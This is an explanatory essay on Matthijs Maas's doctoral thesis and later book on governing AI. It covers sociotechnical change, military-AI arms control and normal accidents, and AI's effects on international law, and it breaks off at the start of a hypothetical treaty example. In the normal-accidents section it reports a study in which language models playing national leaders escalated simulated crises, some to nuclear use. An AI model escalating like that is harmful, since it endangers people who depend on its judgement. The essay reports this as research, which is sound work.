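# Matthijs Maas's Copenhagen thesis on governing AI under change

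## What the thesis asks and when it says AI needs new rules

*Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change: Foundations, Facets, Frameworks* is a doctoral thesis that Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology and international law, submitted to the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law in September 2020. Its subject is global AI governance, meaning the treaties, institutions, standards and informal norms through which states and others try to steer AI across borders. Maas asks how states can govern a changing technology, in a changing world, with legal tools that AI may itself change. He starts from change and the worry that a rule designed for today's AI will fit badly in a few years. Many other proposals start from a model institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and recommend something like it for AI.

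Maas approaches the question through three theoretical lenses, each of which highlights one kind of change. Sociotechnical change is a change in what people can do, or in how they relate to one another, that results from using a technology. Maas uses this lens to judge when AI calls for new rules and what those rules should target. Governance disruption covers the ways AI changes the content, workings or political basis of law itself. Regime complexity concerns the partly overlapping institutions, with no single body above them, into which any new rules must fit.

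### From a set of papers to a book

Maas's early profile at the University of Copenhagen described a different project, a collection of papers entitled "Towards a Global Governance Regime for Artificial Intelligence: Regulating a General-Purpose Technology". A general-purpose technology is one that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy. Maas planned to study how AI might strengthen or erode existing international law, and then what this meant for a global system of AI regulation, particularly in security. These two parts correspond roughly to governance disruption and regime complexity in the finished thesis. The profile does not mention the question of when AI needs new rules at all.

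Maas presented the finished thesis in April 2021 and shared it online on 15 September 2022. In the accompanying post, Maas (2022), *'Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change' (PhD dissertation)*, he judged that most of the analysis had held up "very well, fairly well, or functionally well". He added that he might refine a number of conclusions, and asked readers to tell him which claims had aged badly. He assessed his own work some weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so his assessment does not cover later developments.

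Maas then rewrote the thesis as *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), an open-access book from Oxford University Press that keeps the question and the three kinds of change. In the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) notes that the book has more than 600 pages and over 3,000 footnotes, and that Maas extended the thesis to cover the mass adoption of AI after 2022 and the AI agents of 2025.

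### Why start from social change

AI's capabilities and uses keep changing, which puts older treaties and norms under constant pressure to adapt. It is often unclear when or why a new instrument is needed. The thesis introduces the concept of sociotechnical change to deal with these problems.

Deepfakes, realistic forgeries generated by neural networks, illustrate what can go wrong when lawmakers start from the technology. The first laws came in 2019, when Virginia banned deepfakes in non-consensual pornography in the summer and California and China passed their own bans in the autumn. Liu, Maas and colleagues criticise this kind of lawmaking as too narrow in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, an article that Maas wrote with his supervisor and others during the doctorate. A focus on fake video draws attention away from crude edits that need no AI, and from forged text, which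 may be more useful in political campaigns. They suspect that the deeper danger, which this focus also misses, is that viewers may stop trusting any recording, so that a politician caught on a real tape can dismiss it as a fake. Technical remedies also dated quickly. Early detectors looked for faces that did not blink or had badly drawn teeth, but within months new forgeries had neither fault.

This criticism stems from a dispute over how the law should treat robots. The legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed deriving the legal questions from robots' essential qualities, which he took to be a physical body, behaviour that goes beyond their programming, and the feelings they stir in people. Jack Balkin, another legal scholar, replied that such lists treat the worries of the day as permanent. A lawyer writing in 1991 might have called anonymity and reach across borders the essence of the internet,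 but by 1999 the debate had turned to filtering and surveillance, and by 2008 to the ease of organising crowds. Balkin wanted regulators to ask which features of social life a technology makes salient, meaning newly prominent or newly troublesome. Liu and colleagues mostly side with Balkin, but object that technologies can create new problems as well as expose old ones, and that salience doesn't measure how serious a problem is.

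The thesis also explains how such changes arise. It borrows the term "affordance" from psychology, meaning a possibility for action that an object or environment offers someone. A possibility can go unused because nobody has invented the means, nobody has noticed it, or people have noticed it but hold back. These barriers can fall years apart, so a regulator who watches only for inventions will miss when users discover what an existing system could already do.

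In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change*, a chapter that appeared shortly after he presented the thesis, Maas (2021) treats sociotechnical change as the rationale for regulation. A technical advance gives reason to regulate only when people's use of it changes conduct or relations in a way that matters to the law. Even then, a new statute may be unnecessary. In *The technology triad*, Hopster and Maas (2023) distinguish three ways a legal system can respond. It can apply an old rule (often by analogy), extend or modify it, or create a new one. For instance, existing weapons law can cover autonomous weapons, and the wording of US copyright law already covers new copying methods. Hopster and Maas see no general answer to which response fits best.

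The change is also the rule's proper target. A regulator with a good reason to act can still choose the wrong target by defining a machine instead of the conduct or relation that has become a problem. Technical definitions also go out of date. Maas (2025), *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, mentions that US officials revised their threshold for a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade. The threshold rose more than 400-fold, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001.

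*Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, provides contrary evidence. It finds that the act's special provisions for general-purpose AI models, which depart from technology-neutral drafting, significantly improved its scope and its fitness for the future. This finding is compatible with Maas's position if a rule's rationale is kept separate from its target. A change in society can be the reason for a rule whose text refers to a class of models, as long as somebody keeps the definition current. The finding does rule out a blanket preference for laws that never mention the technology. Maas himself presents his approach as a complement to technology-centred and law-centred regulation.

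### Four layers and six kinds of problem

According to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026), the book divides AI into four layers to help regulators locate the change. Techniques are the algorithms and methods that make machine decisions faster or more accurate. Capabilities are the functions that those techniques make possible and that can complement or replace human performance. Applications are uses of a capability in a particular field. Impacts are the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power. One technique can support many capabilities, and each capability can have many applications, so a rule written for techniques restricts many uses that nobody intended to stop.

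In the book, Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because, as Chesterman reports, the techniques either have both civilian and military uses or do not map neatly onto identifiable harms. Yet for advanced AI he proposes to focus on capabilities, two layers short of the impacts that justify acting. That is a sensible compromise when the feared impact would be very hard to reverse, but a regulator who makes it is again writing rules about what machines can do. The layers show where a rule could apply, but choosing among them also requires judging where control is feasible and how long it can wait. David Collingridge described this timing problem in technology policy in 1980. Early on, intervention is easy but its effects are uncertain, and by the time the risks are clear, intervention has become expensive.

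Once a regulator has found a change worth acting on, the next step is to ask what kind of problem the change poses. The thesis distinguishes six such "problem logics" in its fourth chapter, and the book also uses six categories. The examples and responses in the table illustrate the categories and are not Maas's own wording.

| Problem logic | What the problem consists in | A response that fits |
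|---|---|---|
| Ethical challenges | A use of AI conflicts with rights or values, as when a hiring system discriminates | Audits, duties to explain decisions, rights of appeal, bans on certain uses |
| Security threats | Someone attacks with the help of AI, or attacks an AI system | Criminal law, protection of likely targets, limits on access |
| Safety risks | A system fails or acts in ways its operators did not intend | Testing before release, liability, human supervision |
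| Structural shifts | AI alters the incentives of many actors, though nobody misuses it and nothing breaks, as when faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide | Agreements among the rivals, such as arms control |
| Common benefits | AI could serve many people, but no single actor has reason enough to provide or share the benefit | Public funding, common standards, pooled data |
| Governance disruption | AI unsettles the law itself, as when a trading program commits what looks like fraud and no person formed the intent that the crime requires | Review clauses, bodies with authority to reinterpret rules |

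Rayón-Viña considers the most interesting contribution of this part of the book to be the question of what kind of problem one faces. Regulators can use the answer to look for suitable instruments, whereas a general list of ethical principles gives no such direction.

The categories overlap in practice. An autonomous weapon may break the laws of war, malfunction, and push a rival to deploy its own, and a treaty clause on human supervision would do little about the rivalry. Maas wants sociotechnical change to guide triage, the allocation of scarce regulatory attention to the most disruptive developments, but the table sorts problems by kind and does not rank them by severity. A regulator therefore needs separate estimates of severity. Liu and colleagues' complaint about Balkin's salience applies here too.

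### A test case: AI that finds software flaws

A case from 2026, too late for the thesis or the book, allows a trial of the method. The illustration is not Maas's.

AI systems have become very good at finding security flaws in software. This helps both defenders and attackers, since the same flaw can be fixed or exploited once it is found.

The techniques here are language models that can read code and probe a program repeatedly, and the capability is finding flaws. The applications depend on who is searching. A software maker can check a product before release, and a criminal can use the same technique and capability to look for a way into a hospital's network. Liu and colleagues cite undiscovered security holes as an example of possibilities that nobody has noticed. The flaws here fit that description, since they were in the code for years before AI found them.

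The impact is on the relation between the people who find software flaws and the people who must repair them. If AI makes flaws easy to find but each repair still takes a program's maintainers time, known flaws can pile up faster than anyone fixes them.

If a legislature banned models that search code for flaws, law-abiding defenders would lose the tool, but criminals might keep it. The ban would not fix flaws already found or give maintainers more time to repair them. Lawmakers have overreached in this area before. Chesterman recalls that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, threatened jail for sharing a password with one's spouse.

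Applying the problem logics leads to different conclusions. Attackers' use of the tools is a security threat, but criminal law already covers the break-in, so the case for a new offence is weak. Defenders' use is a common benefit, but it depends on repair work that few people have an incentive to pay for, which is a reason to fund maintainers and to set rules on who learns of a flaw and when. The tools also create a structural shift, because either side may find a given flaw first, so each has reason to search for flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

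Governments could still regulate the developers. Few companies build the most capable models, and delaying a model's release by some months could give defenders time. In mid-2026, concern about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of such models before release. Chesterman notes that the arrangement was voluntary and its benchmarking process was classified. Maas's scheme could include such a measure, but it does not settle whether the time gained is worth losing the repairs that defenders would have made with access to the model.

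### Who can apply the method

To repeat this exercise, an official would need to know how the tools work, how often attackers exploit a flaw, how fast maintainers repair one, and which laws already apply. Rayón-Viña objects that the framework requires analytical skill and coordination across sectors that many public administrations lack, especially where specialists are scarce and political pressure is strong. In the book, Maas looks to governance experts and epistemic communities, networks of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy, to connect theory with official decisions. Rayón-Viña finds this answer incomplete because Maas does not explore in detail how such capacity develops, or who pays for and oversees this work.

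In Maas's defence, rules about techniques also need expertise, as six revisions of a supercomputer threshold suggest. A small office can at least ask what people are now doing differently without understanding the algorithm. The objection about oversight is harder to answer because, as Chesterman observes, the companies that build the most advanced AI increasingly control the expertise that effective governance depends on. A ministry without its own specialists would rely on those companies for its facts, and quite possibly for the earlier decision about which of the six problems it was facing.

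## Lessons from nuclear arms control and normal accidents for military AI

During his doctorate, Maas also studied whether states can restrain the military use of AI. He wrote about accidents in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018) and about arms control in *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (2018). He combined the two subjects in a journal article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). In its acknowledgements, he thanks participants in a 2016 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk for feedback on the argument, so he had begun this work by the end of that year.

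The papers are best read as companions to the thesis, since nuclear weapons are not among its three lenses and Maas does not mention them in his own summary, *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*. They deal mainly with two of the thesis's six problem logics, safety risks and structural shifts. Maas returns to the subject in his 2025 book. One question he lists for it in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* is whether an expert community could bring about arms control for military AI.

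### Norms and experts in nuclear history

In his 2019 article, Maas disputes two assumptions that he found in many debates: that AI arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore calls for governance that conflict with their perceived interests. He argues that norms built into institutions can counter or slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised epistemic communities can prompt arms control. He also argues that many military AI applications will remain susceptible to "normal accidents", so assurances of "meaningful human control" (a person keeping real, informed authority over a weapon's use of force) are largely inadequate.

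The nuclear record gives the first claim some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all other states have promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built, and Ukraine gave up those it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

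It is harder to tell how much of this restraint came from norms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a rival explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the weapon's spread. If they are right, the norm took hold partly because the strongest states wanted it to, and the second assumption Maas criticizes is partly true.

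The claim about experts concerns restraint among states that already have the weapon. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads and better defences until the competition itself became a source of instability. Around 1960 a small group of American strategists and scientists argued that even enemies could gain by limiting the most destabilising weapons. Missile defences were a leading example, because a country that expects a rival's defences to stop its retaliation has a reason to build more missiles or to fire first. Members took the idea into government and to Soviet scientists, and in 1972 the two countries limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

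Earlier attempts by experts to restrain nuclear weapons had failed. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, and Hatz reports Grace's finding that he achieved limited or ambiguous success at best. In 1949 leading American scientists advised against building the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead. In a footnote to the book, Maas discusses the possibility that the Soviet programme would have succeeded even if Truman had decided otherwise, since it appears to have rested on independent breakthroughs. By 1972 the American and Soviet governments both knew that they could not win a nuclear war, which probably made them more receptive to advice. This history suggests that experts can supply a workable idea when rivals are already looking for a way out of an arms race.

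### How far the analogy carries over to AI

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics of such comparisons point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Maas partly accepts this objection. Hatz notes that Maas is among the scholars who see a risk of an arms race in military applications but do not regard AI competition as a whole as one. An agreement would therefore have to be limited to particular weapons or uses.

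Verification is harder. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector who examines a drone cannot see whether its software waits for human approval before firing, and the owner could change the software after the inspection. Showing the code to a rival is also risky because, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, transparency about weapons can reveal vulnerabilities for the other side to exploit.

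Some researchers propose counting hardware, such as advanced chips, instead. Hatz cites Baker's argument that this focus could make verification no harder than what states have handled before. It would work best for very large models, which require many such chips to train, and would help much less with a small program that steers a drone.

Where formal verification isn't possible, Maas and others look to norms, expert communities and measures that build confidence through openness. But inspections backed the nuclear norm, whereas a norm for military AI would have to hold even though each side had little proof that the other was complying and saw great military value in the technology. States have found it easier to give up weapons they considered less useful, which is one reason they banned chemical weapons outright while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

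Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and stability, and it widens the range of policies they are willing to consider. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, on Boudreaux and colleagues' reading, it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Rivals will probably also resist an AI scheme that locks in one country's lead.

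This reply works for only part of Maas's argument. He can refute the view that arms races are inevitable with one important weapon whose spread states managed to slow, and nuclear weapons are such a case. But arms control for military AI is viable on his argument only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the features that made control work, such as verification. Hatz's review cannot show how often the analogy misleads, because of how she selected studies. She included those that draw on a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and left out discussions of the analogy that did not engage with one in enough depth, which would have excluded many of the analogy's strongest critics.

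### Why military AI may have normal accidents

The third claim depends less on diplomacy. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, even if nobody is unusually careless. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators cannot fully see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means there is so little slack between the parts that a fault spreads before anyone can contain it. Managers face a dilemma because tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise.

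Nuclear forces have come close to such accidents. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers showed a major Soviet attack and the United States began taking steps to retaliate. Data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station.

Maas argues in four steps that AI is prone to the same kind of failure.

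1. **Opacity and complexity.** Past studies found 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of commercial software. Machine learning adds the difficulty that engineers cannot formally prove how a network will behave or test it against every situation it may meet. After a failure, they may not know whether to blame a sensor, biased training data, a virus or an adversary's deceptive input. They may also fail to recognise a near miss, and so lose the warnings from which operators of older technologies learned.

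2. **Speed and tight coupling.** Many AI systems act within networks or against competitors, as in high-frequency trading, and can spread an error faster than a reactor could. A supervisor who is supposed to step in may have no time to do so. Adding safeguards can make matters worse, since each sensor or automatic cut-off is another part that may fail quietly or react unexpectedly. People who trust a safeguard may also take greater risks.

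3. **Aims that compete with safety.** A developer close to a deadline has reason to ignore a small anomaly. Companies may keep incidents to themselves for fear of revealing how their systems work, and operators trade some safety for performance.

4. **Military rivalry.** In war, systems must act on messy and incomplete data while an enemy tries to hack or deceive them. Each side gains from reacting faster, and may deploy systems before testing them properly. At the extreme, Maas warns of a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate a conflict much as trading programs have set off sudden market crashes.

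The first step has held up reasonably well. Fujimoto and Benz wrote in 2026 that methods for interpreting neural networks could not yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. They also summarise an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, since superseded, played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five showed some initial escalation, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. The experiment concerned the judgement of individual models, whereas Perrow's accidents arise from interactions among parts. A military that connected such a model to fast weapons could face both problems.

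Maas allows two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. The danger is smaller when an AI system's decisions are loosely coupled to irreversible outcomes. For example, a program that advises on prison sentences may be biased, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for someone to notice and correct an error. The danger is also smaller when everyone involved wants the system to be safe, as in healthcare or transport, because even competitors then have reason to share what they learn.

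### The Patriot friendly-fire cases

Maas's main evidence that a human operator may not help comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system that detects incoming missiles and can largely automate the response. Ding reconstructs three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot. These incidents were a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

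The crew that fired on the Tornado was nominally in control, but had about a minute to decide and little information for challenging the system's output. Maas attributes such errors to automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system's output without question. A person who approves whatever the system proposes adds little protection, but will probably be blamed afterwards. Maas borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this role, because the operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

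The Patriot's technology for telling friend from foe was itself a safeguard, and it performed poorly. The F/A-18C case was further complicated by "ghost tracks", false signs of a ballistic missile that could appear when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. This was the sort of unexpected interaction Perrow had in mind.

Ding draws a different lesson from the other two incidents, in which ghost tracks played no part. The identification problem had already appeared in training exercises. Testers had also found that the system might mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Ding traces these failures to the "waterfall" process that the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, used to develop the software. In this process, developers settle the requirements first and get feedback from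 operators near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive.

An earlier Patriot failure is even harder to call a normal accident. In 1991 a timing error prevented a battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

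### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Research on high-reliability organisations is more hopeful than Perrow's view. It finds that some organisations, including the crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, operate dangerous technology with excellent safety records. They defer to experienced staff, learn from small failures, and shift authority between commanders and people on the spot as conditions change. After the Patriot incidents, a Pentagon task force similarly recommended giving operators more control.

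Training alone would probably not have saved the aircraft, since even an expert crew would have had only a minute to act and a misleading display to rely on. Ding adds that many of these studies looked at military operations in which safety did not compete with combat goals. Improvisation can also cause accidents. In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* routinely ran its navigation system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automated functions. This removed built-in safeguards, and the ship hit a tanker, killing ten sailors.

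Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises both schools. In her account, accidents happen when designers and managers fail to set and enforce limits on what the whole system may do. A system can be unsafe even when every component works as specified. Her view differs from Perrow's in how it would explain an incident from 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. By one reconstruction, the ship's computer automatically gave the airliner a new track number and its old number passed to an American aircraft landing elsewhere, so when the crew asked about the old number, they received data on a descending plane. Someone who follows Perrow would see a freak interaction in a complex system, while a system-safety engineer would ask why no rule required the computer to alert the crew when it reassigned a number.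 Ding also criticises the lack of such a rule.

These objections weaken the general claim that accidents are inevitable. Calling a disaster "normal" after the fact can lead investigators to overlook fixable faults. The objections have much less force against Maas's doubts about human control. If people who write requirements and design displays make the decisive choices years before a battle, then putting an operator in front of the finished machine does little to guarantee human control, whichever theory is correct. Ding's evidence suggests that involving operators while the design can still change would make their control more meaningful. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, a US Air Force software team that worked closely with users fixed a failing flight-planning tool within 12 hours. But that was a single operation, and an error in a flight schedule is easier to undo than a missile launch.

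Maas notes that AI is more adaptable than a nuclear power plant and proposes remedies, which he calls largely speculative. He argues that regulators should not rely on human operators alone. They could make systems less opaque or less tightly coupled, and restrict a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended environment. They could also encourage organisations to share incident reports and to use varied designs, so that one flaw does not disable every system. He supports these measures with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious risk is no reason to delay acting on it.

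These remedies are least attractive where Maas thinks the danger is greatest. An army that slows its weapons may lose to one that doesn't, and armies will hesitate to tell a rival how their own systems fail. Rivals would be more likely to accept such limits if they adopted them together, so the risk of accidents is also a reason for arms control.

### Treaties and talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. In September 2026, AMC Insights, an Uppsala University publication, reported that the states most active in developing these weapons were blocking consensus. It recommended that willing states negotiate separately, with a deadline and decisions by vote, as other states had done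 in the Oslo process that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

Nuclear arms control has meanwhile weakened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, the year Maas's article appeared. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. This left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit on their size.

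These losses bear more on the claim about experts than on the one about norms. The treaties restrained two states that already had the bomb, and turned out to depend on relations between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which embodies the norm against new nuclear powers, outlasted all three. Maas claimed only that norms can slow proliferation. The end of New START does not refute that, but it gives reason to doubt that building restraint into institutions will protect it once a major power no longer sees a benefit in it.

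The cluster-munitions ban may be a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than the nuclear treaties are. AMC Insights counts 111 signatories and argues that the ban has damaged the reputation of states that still use the weapons. But Lithuania withdrew in 2025, citing national security, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. AMC Insights accepts that a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not immediately bind the largest military powers. Such a treaty might still discourage other states from buying the weapons, but it would do little to prevent a flash war between powers that did not join.

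## How AI can develop, displace or destroy international law

Governance disruption, the second of Maas's three lenses, is about how AI affects the law that states would use to control it. International law consists mainly of treaties and customs that states accept as binding. It has no police force and few courts that can compel a state to appear, so it depends heavily on states seeing some advantage in complying.

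Maas worked on the idea before he finished the thesis. In December 2018 he gave a seminar talk in Aarhus entitled "International Law Does Not Compute(?)". In August 2019 he published an article, *International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas, 2019), in which he argues that a new technology changes legal situations both directly and indirectly.

The direct changes come from new entities and new behaviour. A drone that picks its own targets is a new kind of entity, and lawyers may disagree about whether it is only a weapon or something closer to a combatant. Indirect changes come from shifts in incentives or values. If one state could track a rival's nuclear submarines with AI, it might lose interest in a treaty that assumed neither side could disarm the other, even though the treaty's wording had not changed. Liu and colleagues describe a possible shift in values. Supporters of autonomous weapons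 argue that machines could spare civilians better than soldiers do. If governments came to believe this, legal objections to the weapons would lose force, and using them might even seem a duty.

From this premise Maas derives three effects on international law:

- **Development:** AI exposes gaps or unclear points in the law, so that lawmakers must adapt it.
- **Displacement:** AI automates or replaces the making, monitoring, enforcement or adjudication of rules.
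- **Destruction:** AI contributes to the erosion or decline of a legal regime.

Development changes what the rules require, while displacement changes how they are made and applied. Destruction leaves rules that states no longer follow, or no rules at all. In 2019 Maas thought development could in principle deal with many of AI's challenges and the prospects for displacement were "slim". He nevertheless concluded that in practice AI would be destructive to key areas of international law.

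The fifth chapter of the thesis covers the typology. According to Maas's summary, *'Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change' (PhD dissertation)*, the chapter's first two sections cover the history of technologies that disrupted, automated or strengthened international law, and classify their effects. The summary focuses more than the 2019 abstract on how states could use AI to support or contest the making and enforcement of treaties, which would change how much cooperation is possible.

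### When law needs repair

Maas distinguishes four situations that call for legal development, adapting a scheme by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. The examples in the table come from Liu and colleagues, who credit the four situations to Maas's 2019 article.

| Situation | What is wrong with the law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New gap | No rule covers the conduct | Military AI that tracks a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers |
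| Uncertainty | No category fits, or several conflicting ones do | An AI system that seems part agent and part object, so that responsibility for its actions is unclear |
| Wrong scope | A rule covers too much or too little | Company law that lets someone place a firm under an AI system's control, after which other EU states might have to recognise the firm as a legal person |
| Obsolescence | A rule no longer serves its purpose | Rules on prisoners of war, if machines largely replace soldiers |

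Rules can also become obsolete when the assumptions behind them stop holding. The human right to work assumes that economies will keep needing most people's labour, which mass automation could change. *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, identifies a similar problem in the laws of war. These laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They presume human judgement, which is hard to exercise when a weapon operates faster than people can deliberate.

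A rule can also become too difficult to enforce. Deepfakes could do this to human rights law, because investigators would have to work harder to establish that each recording of an atrocity was genuine. This is more troubling than when the conduct a rule governs has disappeared, because the wrong continues while the law against it remains formally in force.

Lawmakers sometimes anticipate a technology correctly, as when states banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers. They can also guess badly. Liu and colleagues recall that legal scholars in the 1960s proposed a treaty on the centre of the Earth. A treaty written early may fix attention on the problems its drafters foresaw and make problems that emerge later harder to address. Often lawmakers do nothing, because of neglect, lobbying or deadlock, and the old rule stays in force while its tension with practice grows.

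### Three ways to automate international law

*AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) divides displacement into three pathways, one of which is the automation of rule-making and arbitration. Researchers have already trained programs to predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A far more reliable system might settle routine disputes or turn a broad standard into instructions for each situation. For example, a commander might receive a specific order to wait ten minutes before an attack, instead of a duty to take "feasible precautions".

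Another pathway is automated monitoring and enforcement. Software could search satellite images or trade records for signs of a breach, and a treaty could provide that some benefit stops automatically when the software finds one. Liu and colleagues note that drafters often assume officials will show some leniency, so a rule that works tolerably with patchy enforcement may be harsh when software detects every violation.

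The remaining pathway replaces law with control by technical design. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig observed that behaviour is regulated not only by law but also by social norms, markets and "architecture", the built or coded environment. For example, a limiter in an engine prevents a driver from exceeding 100 kilometres an hour, which a speed limit only prohibits. Between states, a comparable device might be an AI chip that stops working outside an approved data centre. Under automated monitoring, an accused state can still argue about what the rule means, but technical control may leave it nothing to argue about. The people subject to that control may also not notice that they have lost an option.

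Maas called the prospects "slim" only for a general shift towards automated international law. He accepted even then that AI might help to enforce compliance, so a few useful monitoring tools would not prove him wrong. He remains cautious in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, where he would automate only the parts of international law that nobody contests. He also excludes areas where monitoring would expose military secrets or a state could fool the system with false data, and these conditions rule out much of arms control.

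### Plans for automation in 2025 and 2026

Governments have nonetheless become interested in AI for treaty compliance. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had an inspection regime. That would be automated monitoring in Maas's sense. The convention is a hard place to begin, because states can use the same laboratory equipment for medicine or weapons and have reason to hide what they do with it.

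In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) offer a more detailed plan. They propose that states build AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The plan extends "law-following AI", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues introduced in 2025. The agents would follow either the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties or special rules, with a tribunal, created for the purpose. They would not become legal persons, and the states that deployed them would be responsible for their actions.

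The mechanism is attractive because a state could promise how its agents will behave without letting rivals watch everything they do. But the rivals would still need to know that the agents in use were the ones the state had promised, and this is as hard to check as a drone's software. Maas and Olasunkanmi say the mechanism would be verifiable if it proves technically and legally feasible.

Their proposal fits awkwardly into the three pathways. It controls conduct through the design of AI agents, but the treaty remains the standard, and a court could find that an agent had misread it. The proposal is better described as automating compliance with law than as replacing it. In that respect it is compatible with the doubts Maas expressed in 2019, although he is clearly more hopeful now about what automation could do for treaties.

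There is less evidence of actual use. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI marketed as trained on material that included the laws of war. A model that has learned these laws may still break them, and it is not necessarily built to refuse orders that violate them. Maas and Olasunkanmi largely set aside the use of AI to negotiate or draft treaties. Trump's announcement and their proposal show demand for automated monitoring and compliance, the part of displacement that Maas always found plausible, but not that machines are taking over the making of international law or the settlement of disputes between states.

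### Erosion and decline

The milder form of destruction is erosion, in which lawmakers see that a rule needs changing but cannot agree on a change that works. Cyberweapons are the standard example. Rayón-Viña reports that the book attributes the failure to regulate them to political interests and to conceptual difficulties that arise because they lack clear physical signatures. An attacked state may struggle to prove who was responsible, and an inspector cannot count programs the way they would count missiles.

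Law can also erode through small concessions. Liu and colleagues describe a government that bans a technology after a public scare, finds that many people ignore the ban, and relaxes it to a system of restricted access. It later weakens the restrictions until the law permits whatever people already do, though no one ever repeals it outright.

AI can cause legal decline by weakening the conditions on which law depends. People may use AI to evade the law, as when they wear printed patterns that hide them from automated cameras. They may also use AI to attack the law. Rayón-Viña writes that Maas's book describes AI as an "anti-law weapon" when someone uses it to manipulate public opinion, undermine trust in elections or exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions. The 2019 article adds that AI can cause decline even if nobody sets out to weaken the law. If AI gives powerful states new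 strategic capabilities, they have less reason to take part in a treaty or comply with it.

Liu and colleagues regard decline as the more speculative form. Many people once thought the internet would escape state control, but it did so only for a time. New technologies often help governments watch citizens more than they help citizens evade surveillance. Cause and effect are also hard to establish in international law. AI played no evident part in the end of the nuclear treaties that lapsed between 2002 and 2026, so if another treaty fails, AI's presence at the time will not be enough to show that it was the cause.

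### One treaty and three outcomes

Maas often writes about autonomous weapons, but the treaty below is hypothetical and the analysis is not his. Suppose forty states ban drones that attack people without a human operator approving each attack.

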